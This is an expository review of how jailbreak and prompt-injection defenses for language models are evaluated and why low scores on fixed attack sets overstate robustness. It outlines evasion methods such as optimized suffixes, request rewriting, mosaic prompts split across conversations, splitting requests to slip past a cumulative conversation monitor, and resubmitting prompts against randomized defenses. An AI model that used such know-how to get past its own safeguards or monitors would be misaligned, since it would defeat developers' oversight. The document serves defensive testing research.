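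## Why a low score on fixed attacks does not carry over

The hours of work it took to break Anthropic's classifiers measure how long someone has to search before an attack works, which a success rate on a fixed attack set leaves out. The two measures diverge partly because of arithmetic that applies to any defense, and partly because of how researchers build and publish defenses. Defenses for image classifiers failed in the same way years earlier. Some theorists argue that no defense can ever hold, though their proofs mostly establish less than that.

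### An average and a worst case

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, define the attack success rate over a collection D of n pairs, each made up of a harmful goal G and a string S that an attack adds to it:

ASR(D) = (1/n) · Σ JB(LLM([Gⱼ; Sⱼ]))

JB is the judge's verdict on the model's answer, 1 for a jailbreak and 0 otherwise. The tester chooses D, so the result is an average over the attacks the tester picked.

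An attacker needs only one working prompt for each goal. If A(B) is the set of all attacks that someone with budget B could carry out, the rate that describes robustness over m goals is

R(B) = (1/m) · Σ [ max over a in A(B) of JB(LLM(a(Gᵢ))) ]

where a(G) is the prompt that attack a makes from goal G. Suppose the attacker can also replay the tester's prompts, which usually takes no more than downloading a public list. Every attack in D then belongs to A(B). An average can't exceed the largest value that goes into it, so as long as D tries every goal equally often, ASR(D) ≤ R(B). The fixed score is a floor under the worst case and puts no ceiling on it.

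If a test tries three kinds of prompt on each of four goals, and each kind works on only one goal, a different one each time, then three of the 12 trials succeed and the average success rate is 25%. An attacker who tries all three kinds on every goal succeeds on three of the four goals, or 75%, using only the prompts in the test. An attacker who can write new prompts may also succeed on the fourth.

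The inequality is about the best attacker within the budget, and an actual attack program may not be that good. Adapting an attack can therefore make it less effective, as Google DeepMind found in eight pairings of an attack and a defense. The success rate of an adaptive attack is also only a lower bound on what the best attacker could achieve, though it is usually a much higher bound than a fixed attack set gives.

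### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose a tester runs 100 attack prompts against a defense and none succeeds. If the true success rate for prompts of that kind is p, the chance of no successes is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3%, so the tester can be 95% confident that p is below about 3%. Running 1,000 prompts without a success would lower the bound to about 0.3%.

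However, the bound applies only to prompts drawn from the same source as the 100. A larger sample from the same list makes the estimate more precise but gives no information about other kinds of prompts. For example, more trials of the unadapted attack on Boreiko and colleagues' perplexity filter would have given no indication of how well the adapted attack did.

Even an ASR of 1% can leave a defense weak against an attacker who keeps trying. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. After 300 attempts it is about 95%. The same defense would show no successes in about 37% of 100-trial tests, so a tester could honestly report an ASR of 0% for a defense that most persistent attackers would beat.

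Real attempts are rarely independent, so the formula for independent attempts can overestimate or underestimate an attacker's success. If the 1% means that one request in 100 always gets through and the other 99 never do, repeating a request achieves nothing. The attacker that Devina Jain and colleagues tested came close to this when it couldn't see its earlier attempts. An attacker who learns from failure can do much better than the formula predicts.

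### Scores that become targets

Goodhart's law is that a measure tends to stop being a good measure when it becomes a target. Attack success rates on AdvBench or HarmBench may have been a reasonable guide to robustness before anyone tried to lower them. Researchers now train on public attack prompts and choose settings by benchmark score, as the circuit breakers team did on HarmBench, and a low score makes a defense easier to publish.

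Choosing which version of a defense to publish by its test score can lower the reported score even if nobody trains on the test. If a team tries 20 versions, all with a true ASR of 5%, and tests each on a different set of 100 new prompts, any one version has about a 4% chance of scoring 1% or less through luck. The chance that at least one of the 20 does so is about 53%, and the team would publish that version. The effect is smaller if all 20 versions are tested on the same prompts, because their results then tend to be correlated.

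Nasr and colleagues explain that this kind of overfitting does more damage in security than elsewhere because attackers look for the rare cases a defense hasn't learned. A photo classifier that has learned only the common cases still helps most users, who don't go looking for rare ones. Fixed sets also get easier over time, because their prompts worked on some earlier model when researchers published them and developers have since had time to train against them. GPT-5 Mini, for instance, resisted AgentDojo's fixed template every time with no added defense.

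Overfitting can't be the whole explanation. Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and circuit breakers aren't trained on a list of attacks, yet adaptive attackers beat them about as thoroughly as they beat MetaSecAlign, which was trained on template injections. The difference between an average and a worst case seems to account for most of the gap, and selection lowers the published number further.

In Nasr and colleagues' AgentDojo results, the two defenses with a 0% attack success rate on the fixed template, PIGuard and MELON, also had the lowest rates under adaptive attack, at 71% and 89%. These results don't support the paper's claim that defenses with near-zero rates on public benchmarks are often among the easiest to break. A low score on fixed attacks may help a little in ranking defenses, but it is almost useless for predicting how often a determined attacker will succeed.

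### The record with image classifiers

Defenses against adversarial examples, images altered slightly to make a classifier err, had failed in the same way earlier. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner got past ten methods for detecting such images. An attacker could optimize one image to fool both the classifier and the detector, much as later attackers optimized prompts to get past both a language model and its perplexity filter.

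In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner found a common reason for false confidence in defenses. Some defenses make a model's gradients useless to an optimizer, for instance by adding a step that has no meaningful gradient. The optimizer stalls and the ASR drops, but the altered images that fool the model still exist. Of the nine recent defenses they examined, seven relied on this effect. They fully broke six of the seven and partly broke the other by estimating the missing gradients or working around them. The embedding attack on circuit breakers, which failed until someone changed the optimizer, looks similar.

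Defense designers responded by running adaptive attacks themselves, but in 2020 Tramèr and colleagues still broke thirteen defenses whose designers had done this. Nasr and colleagues list similar failures among defenses against poisoned training data and among methods for making a model forget what it has learned.

One approach held up better. In adversarial training as Madry and colleagues (2018) formulated it, the developer looks for model weights θ that achieve

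min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an image, y its correct label, δ a change to the image, S the set of permitted changes, and L the model's error. At every training step, an optimizer searches for the change in S that most increases the current model's error, and the model then learns from that example. A model trained on attacks computed in advance can learn to resist them while developing new weaknesses. Repeating the search at every step updates the attacks as the model changes, so the training goal approximates the worst-case error instead of the average error on old attacks.

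Adversarial training protects a model only against S, the set of changes it trains on, which for images is usually a tiny change to each pixel. Language has no equally natural set, and searching for attacks takes much more computation. A few gradient steps are enough to attack an image, whereas GCG needs hundreds of thousands of queries to find one string. Developers have still tried adversarial training on language models, with results similar to those for images. R2D2, which was trained against GCG, resisted it far better than it resisted PAIR. Latent adversarial training, which disturbs the model's internal states during training, did little to stop jailbreaks that people typed as ordinary messages.

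Nasr and colleagues point out that simple algorithms that need little compute attack image classifiers better than any person can, so a researcher can test a classifier strongly by running code. Automated attacks on language models are slow and need a lot of tuning, and skilled people often beat them. A low success rate for an automated attack is therefore weaker evidence of robustness for a language model than for an image classifier.

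### Arguments that no defense can hold

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, describe a model's output distribution P as a mixture:

P = α · P₋ + (1 − α) · P₊

P₋ is a badly behaved component, P₊ is a well-behaved one, and α is the weight of the bad component before anyone enters a prompt. Training reduces α but probably never makes it exactly zero. Text that P₋ would be much more likely to write than P₊ acts as evidence that the bad component is speaking, and the model shifts its weight accordingly. The parameter β measures how much evidence each sentence supplies. To bring the model's average behavior within ε of the bad component's, it is enough to enter a prompt of

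(1/β) · (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

sentences. The researchers estimated log(1/α) at 18 to 30 and β at 5 to 20 for Meta's LLaMA models. A value of 18 means that the bad component starts with a weight of about one in 66 million. With β at 5, each bad sentence multiplies its odds by about 150, so four sentences are enough to make it the more likely component. For ε = 0.1, the whole range of estimates gives prompts of roughly one to seven sentences.

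Under the same framework, a system prompt that asks for good behavior lengthens the required attack in proportion to the prompt's length. Choosing the best of n answers adds only log n to the sum in brackets, so when β is 5, the attacker would need one or two more sentences even if the defense picked from 1,000 answers. In a conversation, the model's polite refusals count as evidence for the good component, so the attacker has to write more to overcome them. That agrees with Devina Jain and colleagues' finding that attacks succeeded less often when the defending model remembered earlier rounds.

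The result requires that the mixture fairly describe a real model, that bad sentences keep supplying evidence however long the prompt gets, and that no prompt can make the bad component behave well. Wolf and colleagues could not extract P₋ from a model, so they fine-tuned a copy to behave badly and sampled prompts from it. Those prompts made Llama 2 13B disagreeable after about as many sentences as the theory predicted. But disagreeableness is a general trait, and showing it is very different from giving correct instructions for a weapon. The theorem also does not cover separate filters on a model's inputs and outputs.

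*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) applies Rice's theorem to filters. The theorem, from the 1950s, shows that no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether the program's behavior has a given nontrivial property. A filter that must block all malware and pass all harmless code faces that problem. The paper acknowledges that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory, but notes that virus scanners struggle in practice.

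Their main result does not have this limitation. Suppose a filter sees only the model's output and must block tax-fraud instructions, including encoded versions that the user can decode. For any permitted text, such as a cake recipe, some reversible code turns the fraud instructions into that text. The filter can't rule out that the user knows the code, so to be safe it has to block the text too. Such a filter can therefore permit only everything or nothing.

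This argument relies on a strict standard that forbids any text someone might be able to decode into something forbidden. Real filters block text based on how likely it is to be forbidden. It is also hard for a user to set up a code that turns fraud instructions into a convincing recipe before seeing the instructions. Glukhov and colleagues expect attackers to use encryption instead, and a company could block unreadable output, though this would inconvenience some honest users. The filter can also take the conversation into account, as Anthropic's exchange classifier does.

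Glukhov and colleagues describe another attack, the mosaic prompt, that would get past even that kind of filter. The user asks for harmless pieces in separate conversations and then assembles them. Ransomware, for example, consists of functions that each have legitimate uses. A filter that checks one conversation at a time would not block any of the requests, and a benchmark would record no jailbreak because every answer is acceptable. The user would still need to know how the pieces fit together.

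*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025), published in IEEE Security & Privacy in May 2026, makes the broadest claim. Vassilev is a senior scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to NIST's *Mathematical Proof Supports Transition to a Continuous-Monitor-and-Update Security Model for AI Systems*, issued that June, he extends Gödel's incompleteness theorems to show that "no finite set of guardrails" is universally robust against adversarial prompts.

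The proof supposes that a checker could verify, for some unacceptable prompt x and a large number n, that every program that prints x is longer than n. A short program could then go through all the prompts and proofs in order, find the first x that the checker had verified, and print it. The program has to contain n, but this takes little space, only 20 bits for n = 1,000,000. So a program much shorter than n would print x, which contradicts what the checker verified. There are infinitely many unacceptable prompts and only finitely many short programs, so there are true statements of this kind that the checker can never verify.

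Vassilev's proof does not establish his conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy. The statement that the checker cannot decide is about the length of programs, which a guardrail does not need to determine to decide whether to block a prompt. He also defines the unacceptable prompts as those that the policy blocks, so none of the prompts in the proof gets through. A guardrail that refused everything would meet the theorem's conditions, yet nobody could jailbreak it. He argues more persuasively, though informally, that language is so ambiguous and the possible prompts so numerous that no organization could check them all.

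### Existence and discovery

None of these arguments shows that every defense can be broken. Wolf and colleagues' theorem applies to every model that fits their mixture, provided nothing outside the model screens the text. Glukhov and colleagues' argument applies to output filters that must rule out every possible code.

We also learn little about security in practice from a proof that a successful attack exists. A cipher with a 128-bit key can always be broken by trying all 2¹²⁸ possible keys, but people trust it because nobody can search that many. Similarly, R(B) may reach 100% at some enormous budget and still be near zero at any budget a real attacker has. Vassilev stresses that his proof doesn't show attackers how to find an exploit, and NIST reports that he aims to make new exploits require more resources than attackers have.

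Wolf and colleagues' proof comes closer to a practical threat, because it builds short prompts by sampling from a badly behaved model. Still, the best evidence that attacks are easy to find comes from experiments such as Nasr and colleagues' search attack. Those experiments show that particular defenses fail at particular attack budgets, and a future defense might not fail.

### What erase-and-check guarantees

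A certified defense comes with a proof that no attack in a stated class can succeed, or that such attacks succeed with at most a stated probability. The proof covers even attacks in that class that nobody has invented yet, which no experiment can do.

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, propose erase-and-check. The procedure removes the last token of a prompt, then the last two, and so on up to a limit d. It passes the original and every shortened version to a safety filter and blocks the prompt if the filter flags any of them. Suppose an attacker takes a harmful request P and appends a string of at most d tokens. One of the shortened versions is then exactly P. If the filter would have flagged P alone, erase-and-check must flag the attack, whatever the string contains. Averaged over a set of harmful requests,

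share of attacked requests flagged ≥ share of plain requests that the filter flags

for every possible string of up to d tokens. Kumar and colleagues could therefore calculate their guarantee without running any attack. A filter built on Llama 2 flagged 92% of AdvBench's plain requests, and a small trained classifier flagged all 120 in its test set. The certificate does real work, because GCG needed only 12 added tokens to bring the trained classifier's detection rate to zero when it ran without any erasing.

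The guarantee depends on the filter recognizing the plain request. AdvBench's requests are blunt, and the classifier was trained or tuned on 400 of them before being tested on the other 120. Because AdvBench is so repetitive, most of the test requests probably had near-duplicates among those 400. The 100% result may not hold for subtler requests.

The guarantee also assumes that the attacker leaves the request intact and only adds to it. PAIR rewrites the whole request, so no amount of erasing recovers the original. *Breaking the Assumptions* tested this with 100 fluent, non-adaptive jailbreak prompts from public sources on six open models and found that the number of erased tokens made no difference to the attack success rate. The theorem remains true, but it doesn't apply to these prompts.

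The computation grows quickly as the filter covers more attacks. If the string can be anywhere in a 100-token prompt and d is 20, the filter has to check about 2,000 versions. If the attacker can scatter individual tokens through the prompt, guarding against six of them took 28 seconds per prompt with the small classifier. Each additional check can also flag a harmless prompt by mistake. If 21 checks were independent and each had a 1% error rate, the procedure would block 19% of harmless prompts. Kumar and colleagues measured only 2% to 3%, presumably because the filter tends to treat versions of the same prompt alike.

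In a later comparison, *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) found that erase-and-check resisted GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN-Turbo better than the other defenses it tested, but made the model much less helpful. Since the certificate doesn't cover PAIR, a strict filter probably explains most of that protection. The paper also claims a guarantee for its own defense, but direct PAIR attacks succeeded up to 22% of the time against the better of its two versions and up to 40% against the other.

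### What SmoothLLM guarantees

SmoothLLM relies on the fact that changing a few characters usually breaks an optimized attack string. It makes N copies of a prompt, randomly changes q percent of the characters in each and collects the model's answers. It then checks whether most of the answers are jailbroken and returns one that matches the majority. With enough copies, it cut GCG's success rate from 98% on Vicuna and 51% on Llama-2 to below 1% on both.

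Robey and colleagues call a string k-unstable if the attack fails exactly when at least k of its characters change. If α now stands for the chance that one altered copy fails to jailbreak the model, the probability that the vote protects the model is

DSP = Σ C(N, t) · αᵗ · (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed over t from N/2 (rounded up) to N

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. The attacked prompts for Llama-2 averaged 168 characters, 95 of them in the added string. Swapping 10% of the characters changes 16, and about nine of those fall in the string, so an attack that breaks after five changes would nearly always fail. Voting helps when single copies are less reliable. If α is 0.8 and N is 10, the defense succeeds 99.4% of the time.

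The 99.4% block rate applies to a single submission. SmoothLLM draws new random changes each time, so an attacker can send the same prompt again and each attempt is independent. The chance that at least one of 100 submissions gets through is about 45%, unless the provider notices the repetition.

The certificate also depends on a property of the attacker's string, which the defender doesn't control. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) tested GCG and PAIR attacks on Llama-2 and Vicuna and found that, contrary to the definition, the success rate did not drop to zero no matter how many characters were changed. It proposes a weaker assumption, that an altered attack may still work with probability ε. The guarantee weakens as ε grows. If α in the example above falls from 0.8 to 0.6 because some altered copies still work, the vote's protection falls from 99.4% to about 83%.

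Fluent jailbreaks depart from the premise further, because a request with a few typos is still understandable. SmoothLLM only halved PAIR's success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4. *Breaking the Assumptions* found that random character changes raised the success rate of fluent prompts. Some of that increase might be a judging error. Robey and colleagues had noticed that heavily altered prompts led the model to reply that the question made no sense, and that several judges counted this reply as a jailbreak.

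Robey and colleagues did test SmoothLLM against an adaptive attack. GCG needs gradients and SmoothLLM provides none, so they built a stand-in that GCG could optimize against and tried the resulting strings on the real defense. These worked no better than strings made for an undefended model, which the researchers took as evidence for the defense. But the strings had to transfer from the stand-in to the real system, and GCG finds fragile strings, the kind SmoothLLM handles best. An attacker who knew how the defense worked would more likely start with a fluent prompt that still works with typos.

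## How to test a defense, and the limits of adaptive testing

Robey and colleagues reported that their defense, SmoothLLM, survived an adaptive attack. Such a report can be true and still leave open whether a better attack would succeed. A good test therefore includes evidence that the attack was a serious attempt to break the defense, because readers can't judge the defense without judging the attack.

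### What a convincing test contains

Most of this list comes from the advice for testers at the end of Nasr and colleagues' study of twelve defenses. The rest comes from re-tests of perplexity filters and circuit breakers.

- The paper states what the attacker knows, can access and can spend.
- The attacker knows how the defense works. Nasr and colleagues want companies to give human testers the details of every defense in the system.
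- The attack aims at the whole system, so a prompt succeeds only if it passes every filter and the model then gives the harmful answer.
- The testers run sanity checks on the attack itself.
- People read enough of the answers to see whether the judge scored them correctly.
- The paper reports how many harmless requests the defense blocks, including borderline ones.
- It gives the success rate at several attack budgets.
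- Skilled people attack the defense as well as programs. Researchers who can't afford a contest can at least spend some time attacking their own defense, since they often know best where it is weak.
- The researchers release their code and an easy way for outsiders to send prompts to the defended system.

A test that measures only attack success can make a defense look good even if it refuses harmless requests. In *SoK*, Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran 16 jailbreak defenses on two small models. Two of the defenses cut the success rate of plain harmful requests to 0% on both models, but they also refused all 250 harmless requests. For this reason, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety testing, recommends a joint table of outcomes instead of an attack success rate alone.

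*Breaking the Assumptions* starts a step earlier, by writing down what each defense assumes and what the data would look like if the assumption were false. One of the six defenses it examines watches a conversation for growing signs of harm. After each turn, the monitor updates a running total

Gᵢ = max(0, Gᵢ₋₁ + ℓᵢ)

where ℓᵢ is positive if turn i looks more like part of an attack than like ordinary use, and negative if it looks less like one. Turns that score 1, −2, 3 and 2 give totals of 1, 0, 3 and 5, and the monitor stops the conversation when the total reaches a threshold. A theorem shows that this rule detects a change about as quickly as any rule can for a given rate of false alarms, but only if the turns of an attack have positive scores on average. Splitting a request into innocent-looking questions breaks that condition. The monitor caught only 12% of the successful jailbreaks,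 although nobody had adapted them to it. The original design didn't say how to add up the evidence, so the researchers chose the running total themselves, and another rule might do better.

### Checking that the attack works

One sanity check from research on image classifiers is that an attack without limits should succeed. If testers may change an image as much as they like, they can replace it with a picture of something else, so an attack that still fails must have a bug. Text has no exact equivalent, but testers can lift limits one at a time by switching off the filter, letting the attacker write the opening of the answer, or letting the attacker change the model's internal numbers. If the attack keeps failing on a model that can write the harmful text, the search or the judge is probably at fault. This check would have cast doubt on the original embedding attack on circuit breakers,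 which did worse on one model than an attack limited to ordinary text.

The second check is that a bigger query budget should not lower the success rate. An attacker with 1,000 queries can always stop after 100, so a lower success rate at the bigger budget means that the program is discarding good attempts.

The same reasoning applies when an adaptive attack does worse than a fixed one, since an informed attacker can replay the fixed prompts. Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, a prompt injection defense that checks each of an agent's tool calls against a policy. A language model can update that policy, so an attacker may try to trick it into loosening the rules. The fixed attack succeeded 4.2% of the time and the adaptive one 2.6%. Progent may well be strong, because persuading the model doesn't change the rules. But the adaptive attack did no better than the fixed one, so its low success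 rate is weak evidence of that strength. The results are also preliminary, and the paper gives a sample size of only three for the comparison.

### Reading an invented results table

Suppose a company tests a new filter on 200 harmful requests and publishes these made-up results:

| Test | ASR without the filter | ASR with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Replayed public jailbreaks | 41% | 1% |
| Adaptive program, 10 queries per request | 36% | 12% |
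| Adaptive program, 100 queries per request | 72% | 37% |
| Adaptive program, 1,000 queries per request | 88% | 73% |
| People who know the design, 30 minutes per request | 94% | 61% |

The company adds that refusals of borderline harmless requests rose from 3% to 11%. Its staff reread the answers from the 1,000-query test run with the filter on and found that 85% of the answers the judge had counted as successes were harmful, as were 5% of those it had counted as failures.

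The company could fairly claim that the filter stops nearly all replayed public jailbreaks, but not that it stops 98% of jailbreaks in general, even though the first row could be read that way.

It could also claim that the filter makes this program use about ten times as many queries. With the filter, the program needs 100 queries to match its success rate at 10 queries without it, and 1,000 to match its rate at 100. That is a gain, but it does not make the filter robust. The success rate is still climbing at 1,000 queries, so the table doesn't show where it would stop.

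After correcting the 73% for the judge's errors, the share of requests that really yielded a harmful answer is about 0.73 × 0.85 + 0.27 × 0.05, or 63%. This shouldn't be compared with the uncorrected 88%, because the judge may make different mistakes when the filter is off. The staff would have to reread the answers produced without the filter too.

Finally, the table doesn't show how many requests at least one attack broke. With the filter, that combined rate could be anywhere from about 73%, if the people and the program mostly succeeded on the same requests, to 100%, if the people broke everything the program missed. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) measured this kind of gap for different settings of the same attack. Across two families of attack and three models, the share of requests broken by at least one setting was 18 to 33 points higher than the share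 broken by the best single setting. The paper proposes reporting all the settings tested, which adds little work because testers usually run several anyway.

### What adaptive tests cannot settle

Adaptive tests take more resources than replays, which limits what researchers test. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) reports results only for attackers who know the defense they face. The researchers could not adapt an attack to one of the defenses within their budget, and the paper states this instead of giving a number from a weaker attack. More papers should do the same, because readers otherwise can't tell whether a defense resisted a good attack or nobody had the resources to attack it properly.

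The result also depends on the attacker. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) used language models as attackers and found that defending models became less resistant as the attackers became stronger. On 80 scenarios taken from Nasr and colleagues, a ready-made attack from a public testing framework broke two, and giving it more turns didn't seem to help. The researchers' own program broke six within 25 queries. Both numbers are small, but a team using only the ready-made attack would have reported a third as many successes. *PIArena* (2026), a platform for comparing prompt injection defenses, uses a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, as its attacker. This makes tests affordable, but a defense that holds against a small model may not hold against a larger one.

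Adaptive attacks are also harder to repeat. In the agent-swarm study, attackers did better when they could add successful strategies to a database during the test. They were therefore better informed in later scenarios, so running the scenarios in a different order might change the results.

Defenses are hard to compare when each one faces an attack designed for it, because a difference in attack success rates may reflect how much work went into each attack.

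Even a perfect adaptive test can only find weaknesses or, as Nasr and colleagues write, "fail to prove that the defense is broken". *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which an attacking program revised its strategies over hundreds of rounds to make a model leak secrets. Every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, but a filter in the application's own code, which checked answers before the user saw them, had no leaks in 15,000 attacks. This is strong evidence that the filter works against this attacker. If the attacks were independent, the true success rate would very likely be below 0.02%, but they were not, because they all came from one program. A person might also think of a disguise for the secrets that the program never tried. Guarding a few known secrets is also easier than recognizing every harmful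 answer.

A standard suite of adaptive attacks would solve some of these problems by making tests easier to run and compare. But developers would also optimize their defenses against it, as they have with fixed benchmarks. For this reason, Nasr and colleagues advise against treating their attacks as a target. A suite works best as a first test, after which someone still has to study the particular defense and look for its weak point.

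*SoK* (2025), a survey of defenses against backdoors (hidden behaviors that an attacker plants in a model), similarly describes tests against adaptive attacks as crucial but not enough to show that a defense works. It also notes that many papers still don't release their code.

### How much the attacker may spend

Researchers disagree about what to conclude when a defense fails only against an attack that needs a lot of computation. Boreiko and colleagues count that computation as one layer of protection, while Nasr and colleagues ask only whether someone with ordinary computing resources can break the defense.

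A strict standard makes sense partly because the cost of breaking a defense may fall. Hardware gets cheaper and attack programs improve, but a paper's claim of robustness stays in print. Attackers can also share the cost. If finding a jailbreak that works on any request costs $14,000 and 1,000 people use it, the cost is $14 per person. Encryption doesn't have this weakness, because adding one bit to a key doubles the work of trying every key and hardly affects the user. Language model defenses have no established equivalent.

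However, a standard that every known defense fails doesn't help a company choose between them. The hypothetical filter above would fail, and so would a filter that does nothing, even though the first makes an attacker send ten times as many queries. On a hosted chatbot, those extra queries may get the attacker's account closed.

The difficulty of an attack protects people only if each attacker has to repeat the work. A success rate doesn't show whether they do, and most papers don't discuss it.

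Putting a price on an attack is also harder than it looks. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, estimated what it costs to find a universal jailbreak for several commercial models. Their attacker picks candidate jailbreaks at random from a pool, and the cost is roughly

price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates tried before one works

A careful attacker first screens each candidate on 8 requests, then tests it on another 95 only if it worked on at least 4 of the first 8. If one candidate in ten passes the screen, this takes an average of 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 attempts per candidate, compared with 103 without the screen.

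For chemical weapons requests to xAI's Grok 4.5, the estimated cost was $102 with the screen and $719 without it. Both estimates used the same model, pool and jailbreaks, so the sevenfold difference came entirely from how the attacker organized the search. Timm and colleagues therefore present the dollar figures as a way to compare models rather than as real prices. Varying the assumptions did not change the order of the models.

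### Fixed sets as a minimum bar

The leaderboard, from the safety research organization FAR.AI, also shows what a fixed attack set can do well. Timm and colleagues collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums, and rewrote most of them because companies tend to block the exact wording of well-known prompts. The techniques can be combined into more than 100 million jailbreaks. The team drew 1,000 at random and had an experienced red teamer put together another 500.

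None of the attacks adapts to the model's answers. The team left out methods that do, including GCG and the UK AI Security Institute's boundary point jailbreaking, because running them on so many requests would cost too much. The test covers requests about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, explosives and cyberattacks. A jailbreak counts as universal if it works on at least 75% of the 72 requests in one of these five domains.

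| Model (tests in June and July 2026) | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random candidates | Among 500 expert-made candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

Unlike the last two rows, the first two are conclusive. A model with hundreds of universal jailbreaks made from public techniques has weak safeguards, and showing this doesn't require an argument about adaptive attackers. *Breaking the Assumptions* makes the same point about its own fixed prompts, arguing that a defense that fails against off-the-shelf attacks can't be called robust to adaptive ones.

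The zeros show only that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol cleared a minimum bar, and Timm and colleagues claim no more than that. They estimate that an attacker would need to spend at least $14,200 per domain to find a universal jailbreak for either model, if one exists. That estimate applies only to an attacker who searches this pool at random. An attacker who changes the prompt based on the model's responses might spend less.

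The judge's errors also affect the counts. Timm and colleagues compared their automated judge with human labels on 600 answers and found that it wrongly reported a jailbreak 2.3% of the time but missed 23.6% of real ones. If it missed that share everywhere, a jailbreak that worked on every request would score about 76%, just above the 75% needed to count as universal, and one that worked on 95% would fall short. The true counts are therefore probably higher than reported. The published error rates may also be slightly too low, because the team corrected its human labels only for answers on which the judge and the first human reader disagreed. Any mistakes they shared would have stayed in the labels.

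Because its attacks stay the same, the leaderboard can also work as a regression test, which checks whether a new version has lost something the old one had. Expert-made jailbreaks included 10 universal ones for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but in the other four domains the newer model had about as many as before or more. An adaptive test would have trouble showing this, because a change in the score might come from a change in the attack. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) says JailbreakBench has a public archive of attack prompts for a similar reason, to provide a stable basis for comparison while the benchmark also accepts adaptive attacks.

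Fixed attack sets need to be current and varied. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, tried three famous role-play prompts on GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. None succeeded more than 1% of the time, while asking the harmful question directly up to five times worked for 7% of requests on GPT-4o and 5% on Claude. A defense that did nothing would therefore get a nearly perfect score if tested with those prompts on those models.

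Fixed tests can expose a poor defense with little effort if they use stronger attacks. Luo and Han ran five effective attacks on two older models. RPO, the optimized suffix that Nasr and colleagues had already broken, lowered the success rate by only 2.2% on average compared with no defense.

### Whether practice has changed

The only evidence on whether defense papers now test against adaptive attacks comes from individual papers, which can't show how common the practice is. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (April 2026) says that most evaluations still use fixed lists of attacks, but gives no count.

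Some recent work follows this advice. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) calls adaptive evaluation a prerequisite for credible claims and tests its own jailbreak defense this way. Progent's designers ran adaptive attacks before outsiders did, and He and colleagues tested their prompt injection defense, RETA, against six adaptive programs.

Researchers also use the word "adaptive" more loosely now. *DiffuGuard* (2025) presents a jailbreak defense for diffusion language models, which fill in masked text instead of writing one word after another. The paper describes an attacker who knows the defense, and it reports that the defense held up against three adaptive attacks. The methods it describes include sampling five answers per prompt at different randomness settings and running GCG. An attacker could use both methods without knowing anything about the defense, so the result is closer to a test with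 a generic optimizer.

CASCADE (September 2026) is a careful study, but it relies on attacks chosen without regard to the defenses. Luo and Han compared 19 jailbreak attacks and 15 defenses, gave competing attacks equal numbers of queries, and counted a request as broken if any attempt worked. The strongest combination of defenses they found screens the input, adds a safety reminder to the prompt and screens the output. It lowered attack success by 97.4% on average on the two older models. On two newer models and a different set of requests, it lowered attack success by 96% to 100% and blocked about 8% of harmless requests chosen to sound dangerous.

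However, Luo and Han chose their five attacks by how well they worked on undefended models, and they used the same five in the final test. The new models and requests show that the result holds for other targets, but they don't show whether it holds for other attacks. Luo and Han acknowledge that they may have missed attacks aimed at a particular defense. They say that choosing attacks to suit each defense could look like cherry-picking, and that running every attack against every defense would cost too much.

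Both reasons are fair for a study meant to compare defenses, but they don't apply to the three combinations it recommends. Attacking those three adaptively would take a fraction of the effort of the whole comparison, and a company would have good reason to do it before deploying one of them.
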